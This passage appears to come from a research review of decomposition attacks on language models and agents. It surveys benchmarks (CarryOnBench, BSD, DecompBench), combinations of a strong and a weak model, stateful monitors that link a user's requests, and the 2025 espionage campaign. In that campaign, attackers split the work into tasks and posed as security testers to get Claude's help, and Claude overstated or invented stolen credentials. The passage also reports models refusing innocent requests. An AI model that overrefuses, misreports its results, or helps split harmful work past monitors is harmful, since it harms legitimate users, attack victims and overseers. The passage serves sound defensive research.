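If the log doesn't show whether the user is the painter or the employee, the assistant could ask why they want to know. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (*Useless but Safe?*, 2026) tested how models respond when users explain themselves. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, contains 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student asking how people imitate celebrities online. Simulated users continued the conversation in various ways with 14 models. The researchers measured helpfulness by the share of items the model covered on a checklist of harmless information the user needed.

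The first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the items, depending on the model. When users stated their purpose from the start, the range was 25.1% to 72.1%, and after explanations over several turns it was 37.0% to 75.2%. Giving a reason raised a reply's coverage by 16.4 points compared with the model's average, while complaining about the refusal without explaining lowered it by 7.1 points.

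Explanations also had a drawback. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which at least one reply crossed the researchers' threshold for harmful content.

| Model | First reply | Whole conversation with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4 | 65.0 |

Part of the increase comes from the larger number of replies. But models differ widely, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more helpful with only a small rise in harmful replies. So a model can take an explanation into account without giving up its caution.

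The benchmark was designed to include only honest users, who gave their reasons without being asked, so it doesn't show how well an explanation separates honest people from liars. An attacker can claim to be a painter, and if models give more help to anyone who offers a reason, the attacker benefits too.

Asking about purpose is more useful when the assistant fits its answer to the stated purpose. If the painter says he needs the hall for one day, the assistant can tell him that it is free on the 9th and leave out the rest of the calendar. That is enough for the painter, and the employee who tells the same story learns only that there is no event on the 9th. The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues on lost usefulness does not rule this out. The approach works less well for someone who really needs the whole calendar.

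### Accounts, identity and vetted access

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the request log, or some way to make repeated attempts harder or more expensive. They list reliable links between accounts, reputation, payment, request limits, and credentials that confirm something about a user without revealing their identity. A provider can also restrict what people do with the answers, for example by running an agent in a closed environment or authorising only certain uses.

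Reviewing whole accounts is the mildest of these measures because the provider already holds the records. It suits cases like the one Anthropic uncovered, where investigators have time to compare sessions and can close accounts afterwards. It doesn't catch people whose accounts the provider can't link to each other, and it usually happens too late to withhold the last piece.

Identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as several, and they can help the provider recognise long-standing honest users. But they reveal little about what a person intends to do with an answer, and two verified users can still share what they learn. The checks also exclude people who lack suitable documents or have good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness or an abusive employer.

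Vetted access gives sensitive answers only to people with a recognised need. In the launch example, the firm could show courier dates only to the logistics team. By the theorem's reasoning, it should restrict the piece that the fewest people need, which here inconveniences ten colleagues instead of 200. Vetted access is probably the most promising measure for specialised subjects, but it is much less practical where thousands of unaffiliated students and hobbyists ask for the same piece, since someone has to check each of them.

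Monitors with memory reduce privacy even without identity checks. Liao and colleagues point out that their defence would require a provider to keep and search sensitive histories, which raises questions about consent, how long to store them, and who may read them. Some providers already save past conversations so that their assistants can remember a user's preferences, but a user who agrees to that has not necessarily agreed to have their questions compared with a stranger's. TwinGate needs no names or account numbers, but it also compares each request with everyone else's, so a false match could get one person refused because of what another asked.

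### What a test on real traffic would need

The disagreement is mostly about facts that no public data set contains. Liao and colleagues could not find out how common these attacks are because they had no access to the necessary private logs, and Sun and colleagues note that public collections don't show which accounts belong together or who shares answers. Providers have at least some of this information.

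A provider could take attacks its investigators have confirmed and replay them in a sample of its real traffic. It would set each monitor to stop the same share of attacks, say 80%, before the attacker gets the last piece, and compare how many ordinary users each one blocks. It would have to report results separately for people whose work overlaps with the attacks and for new accounts, and it should count users who never got an answer as well as single refusals. The test would have to give both attackers and honest users several attempts.

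Deciding which blocked users were innocent would be the hardest part, because reviewers would be reading the same ambiguous log as the monitor. The provider could instead measure false blocks on accounts it has good independent reason to trust, such as those of hospitals or established security firms. That would probably underestimate how often other users are wrongly blocked, since an unknown student with the same questions has no such evidence in his favor.

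## What an attacker gains from the assembled pieces

Every time a monitor refuses a courier question, some honest colleague goes without an answer, so the firm needs to know what the refusals achieve. If the firm has posted the hall calendar in the canteen and emailed the leave rule to staff, the employee can work out most of the answer without the assistant, and refusing him protects little. If the courier dates exist only in a system the assistant can query, refusing him may protect the launch.

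Researchers disagree about which of these cases real attacks resemble. One view is that a piece harmless enough to give to anyone is usually public already, so an attacker who gets it from a model saves little besides time. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) opens with a man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The paper cites the case as misuse through ordinary-looking questions, but a search engine would have answered the one about fireworks. The other view is that the hard part of many harmful tasks, such as writing a working program, is harmless in itself, and a strong model does it better than anything else the attacker has.

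### With the model and without it

The marginal gain is the attacker's success with the tested model minus his success without it. Brown and colleagues call it misuse uplift and define it as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them an attacker completes with help from a strong, safety-trained model, and r_weak is the share a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. Anyone can easily get such a weak model by downloading an open model and removing its refusals with a little extra training.

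The attacker's gain depends heavily on what they are assumed to know already. An employee who has seen the hall calendar and the leave rule can narrow the launch date to two days, and so has a 50% chance of guessing it. The assistant raises this to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. For an employee who knows nothing and guesses among twenty days, the gain is 95 points, although the assistant reveals the same date.

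Studies of split-up tasks often compare the attack with asking the strong model to do the whole task. This baseline makes the attack look most impressive because every refusal counts as a failure, but few attackers would give up after one refusal. A weak unrestricted model is a fairer baseline, and a person with a search engine would be fairer still.

### A strong model and a weak one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) measured what an attacker gains by using two models. They observed that many harmful tasks have a difficult part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. The attacker doesn't have to get past a strong model's safeguards, because he gives it only the difficult part, which it has no reason to refuse, and gives the harmful part to a weak model that complies.

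The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and the weak ones were open models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. The tasks included 300 requests for code with a deliberate security flaw, 130 hacking scripts, and images of nude people in various scenes. As controls, each model tried the task alone, once in a single step and once by doing all the parts itself. The table shows success rates in per cent, using each model's better control result. Its strong model is Claude 3 Opus for the code and scripts and DALL-E 3 for the images.

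| Task and weak model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code, Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code, Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Flawed code, Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Images in unrealistic scenes, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

Jones and colleagues emphasise the pair with Llama 2 70B, whose success rate rose from about 3% alone to 43%. But an attacker who could choose any weak model would not have relied on Llama 2, since the much smaller Mistral 7B reached 24% alone. The best pair beat the best weak model by about 24 points. Mixtral gained only six points, which could be chance. To benefit much from pairing, a weak model apparently has to be good enough to use the strong model's work but not so good that it hardly needs it. Llama 2 13B, which failed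 every time alone, never got above 4% with any of the Claude models.

The controls also show that splitting a task rarely helped much by itself. When Mixtral did all the parts of the flawed-code task, its success rate fell from 25.3% to 16.3%. Splitting alone raised Stable Diffusion's rate from 0% to 12% on images of people doing yoga, but adding DALL-E 3 raised it to 54%. Most of the gain therefore came from the strong model. The WMDP leakage experiment by Glukhov and colleagues could not establish this because it had no such control.

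GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, so no security expert checked either. Brown and colleagues also object that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the paper's example tasks, in which case an attacker would have no reason to split them. Measured gains therefore go out of date quickly. Jones and colleagues recommend testing a model for as long as it is on the market, because each new release by any developer creates new combinations of models.

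### Questions that weak models fail and strong models refuse

Brown and colleagues argue that most safety tests are too easy to show any gain. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80% on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing.

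The researchers therefore built a benchmark, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* (BSD). They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weak models without safeguards got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Thousands of candidates (4,800 by one count in the paper, 7,500 by another) yielded just 50 biology questions. Another 15 questions cover computer security.

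The researchers then ran a decomposition attack with a weak attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. The last column shows results for an improved attack, in which a better-trained model wrote the subquestions.

| Tested model | Asked outright | Best conventional jailbreak | Split | Split, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
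| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |

Splitting raised the rate on GPT-5 by 49 points compared with asking outright, but the gain is smaller by the researchers' own formula. The weak model alone does about as well as guessing on these multiple-choice questions. Guessing would score 25% if each question has four options, as in WMDP, which leaves a gain of about 25 points. That is still substantial, since a model that refused nearly every question helped the attacker answer twice as many as he could have by guessing.

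Splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps clearly beat the best jailbreak only on o3 and GPT-5. It did no better than the best jailbreak on either Claude model and worse on Gemini. None of the jailbreaks did better than guessing on GPT-5, so splitting may matter more as other attacks stop working.

The subquestions were less innocent than the theory assumes. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, though their developers would presumably want them to answer harmless biology questions. Either many subquestions still looked suspicious or the weak model wrote them badly. A better attacker could probably gain more, and a model that answered only plainly harmless subquestions might reveal less.

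Brown and colleagues also checked whether splitting a question helps only by giving a model more chances to think. On WMDP questions, which the strong model answers when asked, splitting did worse than asking outright. They therefore conclude that on BSD the attacker gained from the strong model's knowledge. The gain was smaller on the computer security questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked outright.

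The benchmark has two gaps that affect the dispute directly. It treats an answer as correct when three models agree, so an error that all three share would count as a success. None of its filters uses a web search, so a question that Qwen2.5-7B cannot answer from memory may still be easy for a person with a browser.

### What the defences in BSD achieved

The same study tested whether a defender could notice the attack. It measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was demanding because the harmless items were subquestions from WMDP, so they covered much the same subjects as the harmful ones.

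Judging one message at a time, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on subquestions. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the attack data, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. They also built a stateful monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a model judge them together. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the subquestion score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With the larger Llama 3 70B, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, so the monitor seems to need a capable model to interpret the stored requests.

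False alarms still rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's traffic. The monitor also has to know which requests come from the same person, and a provider often can't tell.

### From answers to actions

An attacker may want more than facts, and an AI agent can also do the work, which a search engine can't. Kothamasu and colleagues measured this with DecompBench, the benchmark they used to find that agents refuse split-up tasks less often. It contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with real software, such as databases, file storage and a messaging system. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, and almost half involve either tampering with audit records or financial crime.

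A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. Three safety classifiers judged each of the 1,522 subtasks without seeing the rest of the task, and rated about 97% of them harmless. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with the classifiers on 95% to 99% of them.

Even at these high rates, the chance of a flag grows with the number of subtasks. If 3% of subtasks trigger a flag and the flags are independent, a six-step task has about a one-in-six chance of triggering at least one. A filter that could tell which subtasks belonged together and stopped the whole task at the first flag would therefore block more tasks than the 97% pass rate suggests.

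The researchers ran seven agents on both the whole tasks and the split ones, clearing the conversation between subtasks. A task counted as complete only if every required change had taken place. Fixed rules checked this in about three quarters of cases, and a language model helped judge the rest. The figures are percentages of the 253 tasks.

| Agent | Whole task refused | Whole task completed | Any subtask refused | Split task completed |
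|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 32.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller and older GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The two newer models refused more subtasks, but most of their failures were mistakes in carrying out the work. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute these mistakes to overthinking. These mistakes offer little lasting protection because developers have a strong commercial incentive to fix them.

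As a baseline without a strong model, the researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. It refused nothing but completed none of the 253 whole tasks, so the marginal gain from GPT-5 mini is the full 68 points.

But the weak model never tried the split tasks, so part of the gain may come from having short, clear instructions. The weak model is also a low baseline for 2026. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are open models that an attacker with the hardware can run himself, and they completed 53.0% and 32.0% of the split tasks even with their safeguards on. Compared with GLM-5.3, GPT-5 mini adds about 15 points and Claude Opus 5 adds nothing. For this kind of routine work, withholding a commercial model may only lead a well-equipped attacker to use an open one.

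### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case is the campaign that investigators uncovered by linking sessions. It targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

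The attackers built a system around Claude Code that divided each operation into technical tasks. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The system tracked the whole operation and collected the results, so the Claude sessions doing the work did not have the wider context. This closely resembles the attack in DecompBench.

Besides splitting the work into pieces, the operators posed as employees of security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude's cooperation, so the case doesn't show whether splitting the work would have been enough on its own.

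Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so they gained mainly labour and speed. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so someone had to check everything.

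Outside experts mostly accepted that the attackers had split up the work, but many doubted how much Claude had added. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the splitting was plausible but the autonomy was probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but worried about how much of the coordination the AI had done. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports the more general objection that AI agents do not automate attacks much better than tools that have existed for decades.

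Others complained that they could not check the account. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders recognise an attack. Such traces would help to confirm the intrusions, but they would not show how much the model helped the attackers. That depends on how many of the thirty targets the group would have broken into with its usual tools, which nobody outside the group can know.

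### Newer cases and a limit on the gain

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often AI plays this role.

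Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu that could serve either public health or the creation of a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's classifiers had kept the researcher from its more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design.

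The estimate is Anthropic's own and had no comparison group. But if a provider gives users it suspects a model no better than the open ones they could download, they gain little from its answers, no matter how they split their questions. Honest researchers whom the classifiers wrongly suspect also get the weaker model, but they still get answers.

### Trials with people and pieces that no search can find

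A controlled trial would measure the gain more reliably than a company's review of its own logs. Researchers would randomly assign people to groups that all work on the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group would have only a search engine, a second would also have a weak unrestricted model, and a third would have both plus a strong model with its normal safeguards. Experts would grade the results without knowing which group produced them. The difference in scores between the last two groups would be the marginal gain from the strong model.

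The strong model has to keep its safeguards in a test of how much permitted answers help an attacker. Brown and colleagues point out that tests of dangerous capabilities usually remove safeguards. Such tests measure what a model could contribute if it refused nothing.

A trial also needs enough people. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number per group is roughly

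n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the two groups. If the strong model raised success from 25% to 50%, about 55 people per group would be enough. If it raised success only to 35%, the trial would need about 326 per group. A small trial that found no difference would therefore not rule out a gain that matters for a very dangerous task.

Benchmarks are cheaper than studies with people, and Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in, imperfectly, for a person without expertise. To measure the gain properly, the weak model should have web search and should also answer its own subquestions. The tasks would have to use pieces that no search can find. For example, researchers could invent a firm and put its hall bookings, leave rules and courier dates in records that only the strong model can read. The weak model could only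 guess at these on its own, so any improvement would come from the strong model.

A test like this would measure precisely how well an attacker can assemble pieces, but it would exaggerate the gain where much of the material is public. Tasks that require work, such as analysing new data or getting a program to run, avoid some of this problem because finding the right web page doesn't complete them. These tasks would need a strong open model as the baseline, and researchers would have to repeat the test whenever a better open model came out.
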